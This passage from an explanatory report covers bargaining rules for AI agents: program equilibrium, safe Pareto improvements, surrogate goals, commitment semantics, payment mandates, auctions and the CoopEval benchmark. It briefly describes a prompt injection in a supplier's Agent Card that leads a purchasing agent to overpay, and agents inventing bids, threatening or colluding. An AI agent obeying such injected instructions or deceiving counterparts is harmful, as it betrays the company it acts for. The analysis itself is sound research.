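The outcome also depends on what a program does when it finds no proof. Duclaux and colleagues settled an open question about a program that cooperates unless it can prove its counterpart will defect. When this program meets DUPOC, it cooperates and DUPOC defects. The researchers argue that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The two programs are identical except that those words are swapped, so they must take opposite actions. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. A rule of cooperating by default could therefore be exploited in this setting.

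All of these results assume that the programs can read each other completely. Duclaux and colleagues prove that transparency is useless if each player can change what its program does without changing what the counterpart sees. The stable outcomes are then those of the original game, which here means that both companies cheat. A2A keeps agents opaque to each other, which allows many such changes. A supplier that commits to "I will deliver on time if you are bound to pay" therefore needs another way to find out what the manufacturer's agent is bound to do.

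### Making failure cheaper

Some commitments leave both sides' demands as they were and change only what happens when the demands clash. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party better off, or at least no worse off, whatever their original strategies were. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, introduced the idea with two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each country's parliament leaves the decision to a delegate, who can demand the desert or yield it, and can raise an army or send only a political leader. The improvement takes four steps:

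1. Having an army is better than not having one whatever the other country does, so both delegates would raise one. Nobody can predict which of them would then yield, and if neither did, there would be war.
2. The parliaments tell their delegates not to raise an army, and to treat a clash between unarmed leaders as if it were as bad as a war.
3. The delegates now face the same choice as before under different labels, so they should demand or yield exactly as they would have done.
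4. Wherever there would have been a war, there are now only two leaders making the same claim.

Each parliament makes its instruction conditional on the other's, because otherwise one country could send an army against an unarmed opponent. The argument assumes that delegates never choose an option that is worse in every case, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. No one has to predict who would have yielded or decide who deserves the desert.

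Sauerberg and Oesterheld give a numerical version in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*. Two countries dispute a newly navigable seaway, and each can assert its claim with a navy or an announcement. They agree to each write "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper and reveal the papers together. They also agree in advance on a real outcome, or a lottery over real outcomes, for each combination.

| Choices | Original payoffs | Payoffs with the papers |
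|---|---|---|
| Announcement, announcement | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| Navy, announcement | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Announcement, navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Navy, navy | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Both countries might expect to get 5 in the original dispute. No settlement can give both more than 3.5, so they would reject any ordinary compromise. The papers avoid this problem because every new payoff is 0.6 times the old one plus 2. This leaves each country's incentives the same, and neither country does worse in any row. A country that expected to win can still expect to. An observer can also check afterwards that both countries did what the papers required. In the desert example, an observer would instead need to know what each delegate was trying to achieve.

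More arrangements are possible if the companies can also pay each other. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, propose selling the losses from failed bargaining to an outsider. In the pump purchase, the companies would trade even if their agents failed to agree, but would then give the whole $24,000 gain to an investor who had paid for that right in advance. The agents would have the same incentives as before, because failure would still leave both companies with nothing from the deal itself. If talks failed one time in ten, the right would be worth $2,400, which the companies could split whether or not the talks succeeded. The investor must have no influence over the talks, and the companies must not commit to bargaining badly to raise the price of the right.

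Surrogate goals apply the same idea to threats. Caspar Oesterheld proposed them in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in 2017, according to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems.

Suppose that if the supplier withheld spare parts, the manufacturer would lose $50,000 and the supplier would lose $10,000 in sales. The manufacturer publicly gives its purchasing agent an extra goal. The agent must treat it as a $50,000 loss if the supplier melts down a certain pile of its own castings, which are worth $9,900 to the supplier and nothing to the manufacturer.

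The supplier now does better to threaten the castings, because carrying out that threat costs it $100 less. The purchasing agent gives in exactly as often as it would have to the original threat, so the supplier has almost no reason to change its demand. If the agent refuses and the supplier carries out the threat, the supplier loses $9,900 instead of $10,000 and the manufacturer loses nothing instead of $50,000. The two threats must cost the supplier nearly the same amount to carry out, because if the castings were worth only $5, it could keep making such threats at little cost.

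*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), which tries to install surrogate goals in language models, notes that these goals don't harm the party making the threat, whereas a commitment never to give in does. They also don't require anyone to work out which side has the stronger bargaining position. But the supplier must believe that the agent has the new goal. A ban on all threats would also be an obstacle, because it would forbid the harmless threat along with the harmful one.

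### The problems that remain

DiGiovanni argues in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026) that safe Pareto improvements are unusually robust because the parties don't have to agree on what is fair. Each side can also keep its original demands, so neither loses bargaining power. The agenda also gives several reasons why agents might still fail to use these improvements.

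One problem is that the agents may want different improvements. If talks about two-week delivery fail, the purchasing agent might propose four-week delivery at $85 as a fallback, and the sales agent might propose $95. Both companies would gain from either price, but the agents would again have to bargain over which one to use. The claim about fairness is therefore much weaker when there are several improvements to choose from, though it holds for any single one. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's experiments with randomly generated games, allowing payments made improvements more common but also tended to make choosing among them a harder bargaining problem.

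*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) offers a partial solution. In the paper's example, two AI assistants are choosing a meeting time. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second is worth the reverse, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its principal's favorite, the meeting doesn't happen and both principals get 0.

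A renegotiation program keeps its original demand but adds a fallback. If the demands clash and both programs can renegotiate, each announces a set of outcomes it would accept instead. If the sets overlap, the programs choose an outcome from the overlap. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, each side does at least as well by accepting fallbacks that give each principal the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient agreement. In this example that payoff is 1 each, so the third slot would be an acceptable fallback.

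The guarantee is modest. In the pump purchase, the worst efficient deal is a price of $106 for the manufacturer and $82 for the supplier, and each leaves that side no better off than no deal. The guarantee therefore adds nothing if talks simply end without a deal. It becomes valuable when failed talks would leave a side worse off than giving in completely, as they would if the supplier carried out the spare-parts threat.

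The result also depends on the purchasing agent expecting that offering a fallback won't make counterparts bargain harder against it. This seems reasonable if a counterpart would lose the fallback by bargaining harder, but DiGiovanni notes that some agents might respond only to the fact that the other side uses such fallbacks at all. He also reports that the 2024 algorithm is flawed because it offers the fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation. The repair still needs checking.

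Agents may also need to verify what a counterpart would have done in other circumstances. The sales agent might raise its demand from $98 to $104 because the fallback has made failure less damaging. The purchasing agent would therefore want to take part only if the demand is the same as it would have been without the fallback. A log can't show this, because it records only the negotiation that took place. DiGiovanni suggests that surrogate goals might help, since a counterpart may need to verify only that the agent's goals have changed and that the agent is fully in charge of the bargaining.

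DiGiovanni gives more than one definition of what it means for an agent to keep its demands independent of a fallback, and researchers disagree about which one the argument needs. An agent might demand 60% whether or not its counterpart accepts the fallback, yet have demanded only 50% if it had known from the start that the counterpart would refuse. This agent's demands are independent of the fallback under one definition but not under another.

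The timing of commitments can also cause trouble. Two AI systems might each lock in a demand for 60% of the same resource before either can see what the other has done. Surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments, because an agent that already expects its failures to be harmless has less reason to moderate its demands.

Even a sensible safety rule could prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal. In DiGiovanni's example, a developer forbids its AI from changing its values without human approval. The AI then couldn't adopt a surrogate goal in a crisis where no human could respond, so he suggests a narrow exception. A conduct standard for agents would carry the same risk on a larger scale, because one badly worded clause could rule out surrogate goals or renegotiation for every agent built to comply with it.

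## Rules between format and conduct

A field name is clearly part of a format, and a ban on threats is clearly a commitment. Rules about what a message means, signed limits on what an agent may spend, and auction rules are harder to classify. They can change how agents treat each other while still letting each company choose its own agent's strategy.

### Messages defined by belief and intention

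A2A does not specify what an agent commits to when it accepts an offer. An earlier standards body, FIPA (the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents), tried to. FIPA (2002) standardized a library of 22 message types, including `request`, `propose`, `agree` and `refuse`. Agents had to support only `not-understood`, but they had to follow the library's definition of any type they used.

The definitions refer to what the sender believes and intends. Suppose the purchasing agent requests delivery in two weeks and the sales agent answers `agree`. Let α stand for "the sales agent intends to deliver in two weeks". The sales agent (*s*) may send this message to the purchasing agent (*p*) only if

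*B*ₛ α ∧ ¬*B*ₛ(*Bif*ₚ α ∨ *Uif*ₚ α)

The first half means that the sales agent believes α, so it has to be sincere. The second half means that it doesn't believe the purchasing agent already has a view on α, whether firm or tentative.

Both halves cause problems. A sales agent that repeats "agreed, two weeks" to formally close a deal after long talks breaks the standard if it believes the purchasing agent took in the first message. The sincerity condition applies only at the moment of sending, so a sales agent that intends to deliver when it sends the message on Monday but changes its mind on Tuesday has complied.

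The sincerity condition also excludes every strategy in which the sales agent agrees without intending to deliver. The condition is therefore a behavioral commitment under the test for formats, which means FIPA had included a duty of honesty in its message types.

The case against such a standard has four premises:

1. Companies that don't trust each other need some way to tell whether an agent complies.
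2. Under definitions like these, compliance depends on what the sender believes and intends.
3. An outsider sees only the sender's messages, which don't reveal its beliefs and intentions.
4. Reading the sender's code wouldn't settle the matter, because nobody has an agreed method for working out what a program believes or intends.

If all four are true, no outsider can check compliance. Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, treats this as a problem of program verification. If a sender may use `inform` only for what it believes, that condition is a specification, and a checker has to prove that the sender's program meets it. He saw no way to do this for FIPA's definitions, because nobody understood how to attribute mental states such as belief to programs, though he calls checking syntax trivial. Singh, in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication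 Languages*, argues that even someone who knew exactly how an agent was built could not determine a unique set of beliefs for it.

A rule nobody can check still guides honest developers, but the manufacturer needs the rule most when the supplier is dishonest. The premise about code looks less permanent, since researchers may learn to read some of a language model's beliefs from its internal activity. Even then, the supplier would have to let an outsider examine its model, and companies have commercial reasons to keep their agents' workings private.

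Wooldridge's solution is to replace belief with knowledge, which has an exact definition for programs. An agent knows φ if φ is true in every possible state of the whole system that includes the agent's current state. The agent's state is its memory and its place in the program. Suppose the sales agent's memory records 1,200 housings in stock. It knows that the warehouse holds enough for the order only if every possible state with that record has at least 1,000 housings on the shelves. If thefts can go unrecorded, the agent doesn't know this, and an `inform` message saying that the stock is sufficient would break the rule.

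A checker could prove compliance with this rule, but it would need a complete model of the system, including both companies' programs. Wooldridge presents his language as a proof of concept. The language has two message types for promises, `commit` and `refrain`, because he found none in FIPA's language. With `refrain`, a sales agent could promise not to sell the housings to anyone else until Friday, which is most of what the expiry rule requires.

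### A promise from offer to breach

Singh treats communication as public and defines agents' messages by the commitments they create. Similarly, a raised hand at an auction counts as a bid even if the person didn't intend one, and pressing "submit" in an online shop authorizes a charge whatever the customer was thinking.

He writes a commitment as C(*x*, *y*, *G*, *p*). The debtor *x* owes it to the creditor *y*, the context *G* is the group or marketplace in which they deal, and *p* is the content. If the sales agent promises delivery, the supplier commits to the manufacturer that delivery will happen. The supplier also commits to intending it, and commits to the marketplace that it can deliver. An `inform` message similarly commits the sender to the truth of the content, to believing it, and to having reason to know it.

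The commitments about belief and intention are no easier to check than FIPA's definitions. Singh accepts this but notes that contradictory statements may expose the sender. The commitments about the world are the useful ones for an outside observer, who can check, for example, whether a delivery happened.

Chopra, Christie and Singh (2025), in *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols*, describe how this works in a sale. An offer creates a commitment for the seller. When the buyer accepts, it becomes committed to pay, and the seller's commitment becomes one to supply the goods. On the pump order, the record might look like this:

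| When | Event | What the supplier owes | What the manufacturer owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | The sales agent offers 1,000 housings at $94 each, with delivery within 14 days of acceptance. The offer stands until Friday | Delivery, if the manufacturer accepts by Friday | Nothing |
| Wednesday | The purchasing agent accepts | Delivery within 14 days | $94,000 within 30 days of delivery |
| 12 days after acceptance | The housings arrive | Nothing, because it has discharged its commitment | $94,000 within 30 days |
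| 40 days after acceptance | The manufacturer pays | Nothing | Nothing, because it has discharged its commitment |

If the purchasing agent never answers, the offer lapses on Friday and nobody has broken a promise. If it accepts and the supplier doesn't deliver within 14 days, the supplier has violated its commitment, whatever it intended on Monday. Delivering in week six limits the damage but doesn't undo the violation.

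The supplier might also cancel its commitment. Singh lets agents do this subject to metacommitments, which are commitments about how to handle other commitments. The marketplace might let a supplier withdraw if it pays the manufacturer $5,000. A supplier that finds a better-paying customer could then leave the deal without breaking any rule, and the manufacturer would know in advance how much the supplier would have to pay.

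An observer needs more than a log of messages to track this promise. Delivery happens in a warehouse, so somebody has to supply a receipt or a carrier's scan. The deadline matters too, because in Singh's logic a promise commits the sender to its content *eventually* coming true. Without a date, the supplier could always claim that the housings were on their way, and nobody could use a log to prove otherwise.

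Missing messages are also ambiguous. Chopra and colleagues point out that a seller that has received no payment message cannot tell whether the buyer never sent one or the network delayed it. In their example, the seller's software sends up to five daily reminders, stopping if the payment arrives. A rule about promises should therefore state which side bears the risk of a lost message.

A rule that `accept` creates a commitment is a format rule, because an agent can obey it and still deliver late or never. A rule that agents must keep their commitments restricts their strategies. But defining `accept` makes this second rule much easier to apply, because both companies and the marketplace can tell from the record who owed what, and by when. A committee could write that definition without taking a position on how agents should bargain.

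### What current protocols leave to interpretation

Current protocols do little to ensure that agents understand each other's messages. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 agent protocols on nine features, three each for transport, message structure and meaning. Most protocols did well on transport and structure. MCP had little or no support for the three meaning features: clarifying ambiguous requests, keeping a shared context and verifying that an interpretation is correct. A2A did better than most, with explicit support for clarification and context and partial support for verification.

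These marks reflect the researchers' own interpretations of the specifications. Yuan and colleagues also write that A2A does not determine whether two agents interpret a request the same way, so A2A's good mark for clarification seems to mean that an agent can ask a question, with no guarantee that it will. When a protocol leaves meaning open, developers have to handle it in prompts and custom code, and agents from different companies may work together less well than their shared format suggests.

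In *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents*, Fleming, Muscariello and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view of A2A and MCP. A request to "book a ticket to New York" can be valid and still leave out the airport, the date and the class. FIPA's messages had a field for naming a shared vocabulary, but agents with different vocabularies had no way to reconcile them. Fleming and colleagues propose an extra layer of software in which two agents first agree on a versioned schema, a machine-readable list of the terms and details that a task needs. The software checks each message against the schema and requests clarification if anything is missing or ambiguous.

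Tests of the approach used flight requests that left the choice of airline open. Claude Sonnet got none of these right when it had to guess, 67% when it could ask questions in its own words, and 72% with the schema. On ambiguous general-knowledge questions, the scores were 35%, 44% and 52%. A program that always knew the right answer replied to the agent's questions, but real counterparts won't always know it. Removing the list of possible airlines from the schema left the flight score at 72%, so most of that gain probably came from making the agent check each detail.

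A schema for the pump order could define the price as dollars per housing and "two weeks" as 14 days from acceptance to arrival. It would prevent mistakes like GPT-4o-mini putting the unit price in the field for the total. But two agents can agree on every term in an offer and still disagree about whether the offer binds anyone. Chopra and colleagues give the example of "quote", which can mean the last price on a stock exchange or an offer to sell. Only the offer to sell commits the sender to anything, so a vocabulary for trading agents has to cover obligations as well as products and dates.

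Some software can already block messages that contradict earlier ones. *Kiko* (Christie, Singh and Chopra, 2023) uses a purchase protocol with four messages: a request for a quote, a quote, a decision to buy and a rejection. An adapter between the agent and the network tracks each purchase. If a programming error makes the buyer's agent try to send both a decision to buy and a rejection for the same quote, the adapter sends neither. The companies' reasoning stays private, so a seller can give repeat customers a lower price and a buyer can set any limit it likes.

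This purchase protocol is more restrictive than a pure format. It has no message for a threat, and it allows only one price per purchase, so the agents would have to open a new purchase for every counteroffer. The adapter guarantees only that the agent using it sends valid messages. It can't determine whether the seller will ship the goods.

### What a payment mandate can and cannot limit

Tracking commitments is easier if the parties sign them. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 as a way to add payments to A2A and MCP. Its first public version used signed documents called mandates:

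- An intent mandate sets out what an agent may buy when the user isn't there to approve the purchase. It can limit the merchants and products, require that the purchase be refundable, and set an expiry time.
- A cart mandate covers a particular purchase. The merchant signs the items and the price, and the user then approves them.
- A payment mandate tells the payment network and the bank that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

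The protocol's first users were consumers and shops, but the same approach would work for the pump order. The manufacturer could sign a mandate that lets its agent buy up to 1,000 housings from three named suppliers, for no more than $106,000 in total, by Friday. The signature would show that the limits are genuine. If a malicious instruction in a supplier's Agent Card tricked the purchasing agent into trying to pay $130,000, the payment system could refuse the payment. If it went through anyway, the manufacturer could prove that its agent had exceeded its authority.

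The mandate mainly protects the manufacturer from its own agent and does little to control how the agents treat each other. The purchasing agent could invent a rival bid, or pay $106 a housing when $94 was available, without going over the limit. The mandate also doesn't stop the sales agent from threatening to withhold spare parts, because the sales agent never signed it. Some instructions are too vague for a payment system to check. If the manufacturer asks for "good-quality housings", somebody has to judge whether the goods qualify.

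The merchant's signature on a cart comes closer to a rule about conduct. A signed offer at $94 that expires on Friday is what the expiry rule requires, and the manufacturer can show it to a marketplace or a court. The signature proves that the supplier made the promise, but the supplier can still break it.

A mandate can also weaken the manufacturer's bargaining position. If the sales agent can read that the purchasing agent may spend up to $106 a housing, it can demand a price close to that and take nearly all the gains from the deal. The manufacturer should therefore keep the limit from the supplier, for example by having a payment provider confirm only that the final price is within it.

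The manufacturer could also exploit this feature. It might sign a mandate for at most $84 a housing, show it to the supplier and let its staff go home. If the supplier believes that nobody can issue a new mandate in time, its best choice is to accept $84, which is above its limit of $82 for the earlier delivery. But if the supplier has meanwhile bound its own agent to refuse anything below $104, there will be no deal. The mandate, a tool for controlling spending, would then have caused the clash of commitments that safe Pareto improvements aim to make less harmful.

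Requiring a mandate with certain fields is a matter of format. A payment network that refuses to pay above the mandate's limit restricts what the agent can do, but the manufacturer chose that limit. The standards body defined how to record it without having to decide how much anyone should pay.

### An auction that makes honesty pay

Another approach is to design the negotiation so that agents have no reason to lie. In the early 1990s, researchers studying negotiating software imagined a standards committee where designers from IBM, Apple, Toshiba and Sony agree on rules for handheld assistants that schedule meetings. One designer might want quick agreements, another might want rules that nobody can manipulate, and another might want the highest average benefit. The committee would set the public rules, and each company would keep its agent's strategy private.

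The same research used a telephone as an example. When a customer dials a long-distance number, the phone collects a price per minute from each carrier's computer and picks the lowest. MCI would take the call for as little as 18 cents a minute, AT&T for 20 cents and Sprint for 23 cents.

Suppose the winner is paid what it bid. If MCI bids 18 cents, it wins but earns only the least it would accept, so it has a reason to ask for more. If it guesses that no rival will go below 22 cents and bids 21, it loses to AT&T's 20, and the call goes to a carrier with higher costs. All three companies also have a reason to spend money predicting one another's bids.

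Now suppose the lowest bidder still wins but receives the second-lowest bid. This is a second-price auction. MCI bids 18 cents, wins and receives 20. Honest bidding is now best for MCI, whatever the others do:

- If the lowest rival bid is above 18 cents, MCI wins with an honest bid. Any other winning bid would earn the same amount, and a bid above the rival's would lose the call.
- If the lowest rival bid is below 18 cents, MCI loses with an honest bid. It could win only by bidding even lower, and would then receive less than it is willing to accept.

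The same reasoning applies to AT&T and Sprint. MCI's bid affects whether it wins but not how much it is paid, so MCI gains nothing by predicting its rivals' bids. The customer pays 20 cents, 2 cents more than MCI's minimum. The rule adds less than 2 cents to the price, though, because MCI would probably have bid more than 18 cents if it were paid what it bid.

With the second-price rule, a standards body doesn't need to audit each carrier's costs to get honest bids. A tester only has to check that the phone picks the right winner and pays the right amount, which takes a few lines of code.

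Rules like this are sensitive to the details of the task. Suppose two delivery agents at a post office can pool their letters. Each would have to travel an 8-mile loop to deliver its own letters, but one trip around the loop would deliver them all. If both are honest, they toss a coin for the job, and each travels 4 miles on average. Now suppose one agent hides a letter addressed to a house a mile from the post office. Its remaining letters appear to require only 6 miles of travel, so it would never agree to travel 8. The only efficient division that both agents would accept then gives all the declared letters to the other agent, and the agent that hid the letter travels only 2 miles to deliver it.

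A small change to the rules removes this advantage. The agents still use a lottery to decide who delivers everything, but they choose the odds that maximize the product of their declared gains, as in the Nash solution. If the first agent makes the trip with probability *q*, its declared gain is 6 − 8*q* and the other agent's gain is 8*q*. The product is highest at *q* = 3/8. The first agent then travels 8 miles with probability 3/8 and 2 miles otherwise, which averages 4.25 miles, more than it would have travelled if it had been honest.

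Under these rules, an agent never gains by hiding a letter if making two sets of deliveries together takes no more work than making them separately. On some maps, though, it can still gain by claiming to have an extra letter and writing one on the spot if the other agent asks to see it. A committee therefore can't assume that rules that prevent lying in one market will prevent it in another.

### Testing mechanisms on language models

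An honest bid may be optimal in theory, but a language model won't necessarily make one. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes CoopEval, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. It keeps the models and games the same and changes only the interaction rules. Six language models played five mixed-motive games, making more than 50,000 decisions.

CoopEval compares four types of mechanism. The prisoner's dilemma from the delivery stage of the pump purchase (3 each if both keep the deal, 1 each if both cheat, 4 for a lone cheater and 0 for its partner) shows how they can work:

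- **Repetition.** The same agents meet again, so one that cheats now may suffer for it later.
- **Reputation.** Agents meet new partners, who can see how they behaved before. In one version they see only the agent's own recent record. In the other they also see the records of its past partners, those partners' partners, and so on.
- **Mediation.** Each agent may hand its decision to a mediator. In the delivery game, the mediator could keep the deal if both agents delegate and cheat if only one does. An agent that refuses to delegate then gets at most 1, while two that delegate get 3 each.
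- **Contracting.** The agents agree on payments that depend on what they do. If a company that cheats has to pay the other 2, cheating on an honest partner yields 2 instead of 4. Keeping the deal with a cheater also yields 2, against 1 for cheating back, so each company does best by keeping the deal.

In theory, all four mechanisms can support cooperation. Tewolde reports a theorem that if some outcome is better for every player than an equilibrium of the original game, each mechanism can make that outcome an equilibrium that remains one at every stage of play.

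The models' results were much less even. On this scale, 0 is the outcome when everyone defects and 1 is the cooperative outcome:

| Mechanism | Average score in four social dilemmas |
|---|---|
| None | 0.072 |
| Reputation, with partners' records | 0.227 |
| Reputation, own record only | 0.321 |
| Repetition | 0.587 |
| Mediation | 0.695 |
| Contracting | 0.801 |

Tewolde suggests that contracts and mediation are easier for the models to understand than reputation. A contract states the penalty for cheating, and under mediation an agent only has to decide whether to delegate. With reputation, an agent has to predict a partner's behavior from its history. More history made the results worse, and expressions of uncertainty about other players appeared far more often in the models' written reasoning under reputation than under any other mechanism.

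The researchers also simulated what happens if people copy or use successful models more often. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperated, died out, and the average score fell to 0.021. The score rose to 0.992 with repetition, 1.000 with mediation and 0.999 with contracting. A marketplace with suitable rules might therefore encourage developers to build cooperative agents even if nobody inspects those agents.

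The ranking is provisional. Tewolde stresses that CoopEval tested only one or two versions of each mechanism. The agents proposed and voted on the contracts and mediators, which may partly explain why those mechanisms succeeded. The reputation systems gave agents no way to agree on what counts as bad behavior, and a version with a shared norm might do better. The games were also simple, whereas a contract over pump housings would need someone to check whether the goods arrived on time and to transfer the payment.

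Later experiments in the same research program gave agents a score for how similarly they and their counterpart make decisions. Cooperation generally rose with the score, but it changed little when the researchers replaced meaningful scores with arbitrary ones. An agent might be able to exploit others just by obtaining a high score.

Tewolde proposes a *mechanism card* for each mechanism, similar to the model cards that AI companies publish. The card would list what infrastructure the mechanism needs, what its designers have proved about it, which version they tested, how well it performed and what safety failures they saw. This is attractive for a standards body to review because the body can test published rules with many different agents, without access to any company's private strategy.

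### Where interaction rules fall short

Interaction rules can replace some standards of conduct when an operator controls the platform, sees what the agents do there and can move money between them. The second-price rule removes the need for a ban on misstating costs, and an enforced penalty can largely replace a duty to keep promises. Two companies that deal directly over A2A have no such operator. If they want a mediator or a contract, they first have to agree on which one, who will run it and who will pay for it.

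A trade between one buyer and one seller is also harder to design than the telephone auction. In the version with delivery in four weeks, the manufacturer would pay up to $100 a housing and the supplier would accept as little as $80. A platform could make both agents honest by charging the manufacturer the supplier's stated price and paying the supplier the manufacturer's stated ceiling, because neither agent could then improve its terms by lying. But the manufacturer would pay $80 and the supplier would receive $100, so somebody else would have to contribute $20 a housing, or $20,000 for the order.

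The 1983 Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem shows that this problem is general. If both sides keep their limits private, can walk away and can't be sure that a profitable deal exists, no set of rules can guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. A committee writing rules for such purchases would have to either accept that some good deals will fail or find someone to pay the subsidy.

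Collusion causes a different problem, because the argument for honest bidding assumes that each carrier acts alone. If AT&T secretly agrees to bid 25 cents, the second-lowest bid becomes Sprint's 23, and the customer pays 3 cents more per minute. MCI can share the extra money with AT&T. The phone has still followed its rules, so a test of the auction would find nothing wrong. Tewolde lists collusion as an open question for cooperation mechanisms in general. CoopEval scores agents on the benefits to the players, so a high score in a market game could come at the expense of customers who aren't playing.

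Agents can also make threats outside the mechanism. Suppose MCI warns AT&T that it will stop carrying AT&T's traffic elsewhere unless AT&T bids above 25 cents. The auction accepts only numbers, but MCI can send the warning through any other channel. AT&T might then give up the call even though an honest bid would be best within the auction. The sales agent could likewise send the manufacturer its threat over spare parts in a separate A2A task. Preventing such threats takes a rule that covers the companies' wider dealings and somebody outside the auction to apply it.

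Finally, the operator has to be honest. The customer's phone sees every bid and pays MCI the second-lowest, so it could invent a bid of 18.1 cents and save 1.9 cents a minute. The phone would have no reason to do this if it paid MCI what MCI bid. The second-price rule frees the carriers from guessing, but it again rewards the buyer's side for inventing a rival bid. MCI would have to trust the phone's maker or see proof that the other bids were real, such as signatures from the carriers that made them.

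## Which rules are followed without enforcement

Auctions and mediators need an operator, and two companies that deal directly over A2A don't have one. If nobody can punish a breach, the companies can rely only on self-enforcing rules, meaning rules that neither company gains by breaking while the other follows them.

There is a simple argument that message formats enforce themselves and rules of conduct don't:

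1. A format solves a coordination problem, in which each company mainly wants to use whatever the others use.
2. A rule of conduct solves a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company wants the others to follow the rule but does better by breaking it.
3. Solutions to coordination problems enforce themselves, and solutions to prisoner's dilemmas don't.
4. A voluntary standards body can publish a rule but can't punish anyone for ignoring it.

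If all four premises are true, a voluntary body should write formats and leave conduct to somebody with the power to punish.

The distinction between the two problems comes from political science, where Abbott and Snidal based a typology of standards on it in *International "Standards" and International Governance* (2000; journal version 2001). They contrast the prisoner's dilemma behind ordinary harmful side effects, such as pollution, with the coordination problem in networks, where each member benefits when others join. They also separate physical or technological side effects from those caused by government policy.

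Abbott and Snidal distinguish four situations. Choosing a message format is a technological coordination problem, and agreeing which digital signatures to recognize across borders is a policy coordination problem. A factory that pollutes a river creates a physical dilemma, and a country that relaxes its rules to attract AI companies may create a policy dilemma. Abbott and Snidal find that each situation typically leads to its own mix of private and public bodies, at national, regional or global level.

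Holznagel and Werle (2004) write in *Sectors and Strategies of Global Communications Regulation* that solutions to coordination problems "tend to be self-enforcing", so companies can reach them voluntarily. They argue that regulation needs political authority because businesses won't volunteer to bear costs that would otherwise fall on third parties. They also warn that many real measures combine coordination and regulation.

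### The two payoff tables

Suppose the manufacturer has built its purchasing agent for format A and the supplier has built its sales agent for format B. Each cell gives the manufacturer's payoff first.

| | Supplier uses A | Supplier uses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Manufacturer uses A** | 4, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Manufacturer uses B** | 0, 0 | 3, 4 |

If the manufacturer expects the supplier to use A, it gets 4 by using A and nothing by using B. The supplier prefers B, but it also does best with A if it expects the manufacturer to use A. Both using A is therefore an equilibrium, and so is both using B. Nobody has to enforce either one, because a company that switches alone can't trade.

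Delivery and payment look different. This is the earlier prisoner's dilemma with a stronger temptation, since a company that cheats an honest partner now gets 5 instead of 4:

| | Supplier keeps the deal | Supplier cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Manufacturer keeps the deal** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Manufacturer cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Cheating still pays better whatever the other company does, so both end up with 1.

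### How much detection repeated dealing needs

The second table describes a single deal. If the companies trade every month, each has something to lose by cheating. Let δ be the weight a company gives to next month's payoff relative to this month's. δ is lower if the company is impatient or may never deal with this counterpart again. Both companies keep their deals until one detects a breach, and then both cheat in every later deal. If one company breaches, the other detects it with probability *q*.

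Cheating once brings in 5 instead of 3, an immediate gain of 2. If the breach comes to light, the cheater gets 1 instead of 3 in every later month. That loss is worth 2δ + 2δ² + 2δ³ + …, which adds up to 2δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the deal therefore pays when

2 ≤ *q* × 2δ/(1 − δ), or *q* ≥ (1 − δ)/δ

At δ = 0.9, at least 0.1/0.9 of breaches, or about 11%, must be detected to make honesty worthwhile. At δ = 0.99, about 1% is enough. At δ = 0.5, every breach must be detected, and at lower values even that is not enough.

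Eleven percent is a low threshold, so regular trading partners may be able to keep many rules of conduct without an outside enforcer. Holznagel and Werle's argument about third parties is also weaker here, because a manufacturer can stop buying from a supplier that cheats, whereas people downstream of a polluting factory may have no dealings with it to break off.

The figure of 11% depends on some generous assumptions, though. With δ still at 0.9:

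- If another customer offers so much that cheating yields 9 instead of 5, the gain from cheating triples, and so does the threshold, to 33%.
- A2A lets anyone publish an Agent Card on a new domain. If a cheater can return under a new name and regain its partner's trust after three months, detection has to reach 41%.
- An honest supplier can be late because of a storm. If mistakes like this end cooperation in 5% of the months in which both sides are honest, detection has to reach 21%.

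Repetition also doesn't guarantee cooperation. If each company expects the other to cheat every month, cheating every month is still an equilibrium. The companies need a shared understanding of what counts as a breach and how to respond to one, and a voluntary body could publish a standard that defines both.

*Learning from regulatory failure*, an experiment with groups of people who shared a limited resource, gives some idea of how well agreements work without penalties. In the experiment, 96% of the groups agreed on how to manage the resource, but only about a third set up penalties. The groups with penalties cooperated better, with a median score of 397.5 tokens against 357.7 for the rest, but the groups without them still scored 90% as much. The groups also chose for themselves whether to have penalties, so the more cooperative ones may have been more likely to set them up.

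### Fights over formats

The first payoff table gives each company an extra point if its own format wins. Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, use the same structure to explain why choosing a standard can be contentious. When the private benefit of winning is small, companies may agree on a standard in a meeting. As that benefit grows, they push harder for their own technology, perhaps because they have already invested in it, hold patents on it or have a head start in building products. Sony put a Blu-ray player in its PlayStation to help Blu-ray beat HD-DVD. A fight over 56K modems seems to have made consumers wait to buy, and ended only when the industry adopted a protocol with elements of both sides' designs.

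Compromise isn't always possible. Büthe and Mattli give the example of electrical plugs, which differ even among countries with the same household voltage. Engineers have found no plug that fits more than a few countries' outlets and is at least as safe as current ones, so a common standard would eventually require many countries to replace every outlet.

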